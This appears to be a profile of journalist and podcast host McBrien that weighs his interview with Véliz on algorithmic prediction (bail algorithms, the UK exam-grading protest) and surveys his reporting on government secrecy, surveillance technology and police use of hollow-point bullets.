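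Podcast hosts usually praise their guests' books, so McBrien's compliments are weak evidence of his views. His remarks about democracies and prediction markets are better evidence because he volunteered them.

He also raised the most obvious objection with Véliz, that today's algorithms may only be an attempt to improve our guesses with data, by people who know the future is uncertain and want to narrow the possibilities. Véliz advises people to prepare instead of predicting, and he asked why they couldn't do both. He framed this as something a critic might say, so he may not have believed it himself.

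Véliz replied that people should do both, and that she checks her weather app every day. She objected to predicting people. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but telling a student that she will fail may help make her fail. Véliz was happy for scientists to use AI to predict which molecules might make good antibiotics, because they then test the molecules in a laboratory.

This is a good distinction, and it makes her position more moderate than the comparison with Delphi suggests. She went too far, though, when McBrien asked how her ideas apply to the law. Véliz said that people can't argue against a prediction used to decide bail or a sentence, because predictions can't be verified or falsified. But researchers can check how often the people an algorithm rated as dangerous committed crimes after their release. They can't do this for people the court kept in jail, so the algorithm's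 mistakes about them stay hidden. That is a serious problem that calls for careful testing and a right of appeal, but it doesn't show that such predictions are meaningless.

McBrien's only extended comment on AI itself came near the end, when he said he had been thinking a lot about how people react to it now that it is everywhere. He saw a "flattening of aesthetics", with people returning to sketchy, hand-drawn styles as an antidote and sharing images that AI supposedly could never make. He seemed to like this response, describing it as a celebration of the oddness of human experience, and asked Véliz for other examples of people rebelling against "the tyranny of prophecy".

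Véliz gave McBrien an example from Britain. When the pandemic stopped students from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. Students protested, and the government backed down. Véliz thinks they succeeded because the algorithm had treated so many people badly at once and in public. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may never find out why, and has nobody to protest with.

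McBrien also connected the book to an earlier guest, Joey Kellner, who studies how people in collapsing societies turn to astrologers and fortune tellers. When that interview came out in November 2025, McBrien joked on social media that the Soviet collapse surely had no bearing on the present. His interest in prophecy therefore seems to come at least as much from worries about American politics as from AI.

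### His articles

McBrien's journalism touches on technology mostly when it involves government secrecy. In October 2025 he published a letter on Lawfare in which the watchdog group American Oversight asked the administration to preserve a US attorney's disappearing Signal messages, arguing that they could count as federal records. The same month, he shared the news that two legal groups had sued to learn how immigration agencies use surveillance technology from the Israeli companies Paragon and Cellebrite. In both cases he was reporting other people's demands, though his choice of stories suggests that he cares about disclosure. He was more direct about a Lawfare project on troop deployments inside the United States, which he said had revealed "a disturbing lack of transparency".

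He has also written an essay on how government agencies use social media. Pew Research Center's *Federal agency X accounts are getting far more engagement* (2026) found that engagement with these accounts was much higher in the second Trump administration than in the last year of the Biden administration. Engagement includes angry replies, so it doesn't measure approval.

In an essay for The Baffler, McBrien describes how hollow-point bullets, which expand when they hit the body and which humanitarians once deplored, became the usual choice of American police. He argues that limits on police force are easy to remove and much harder to restore.
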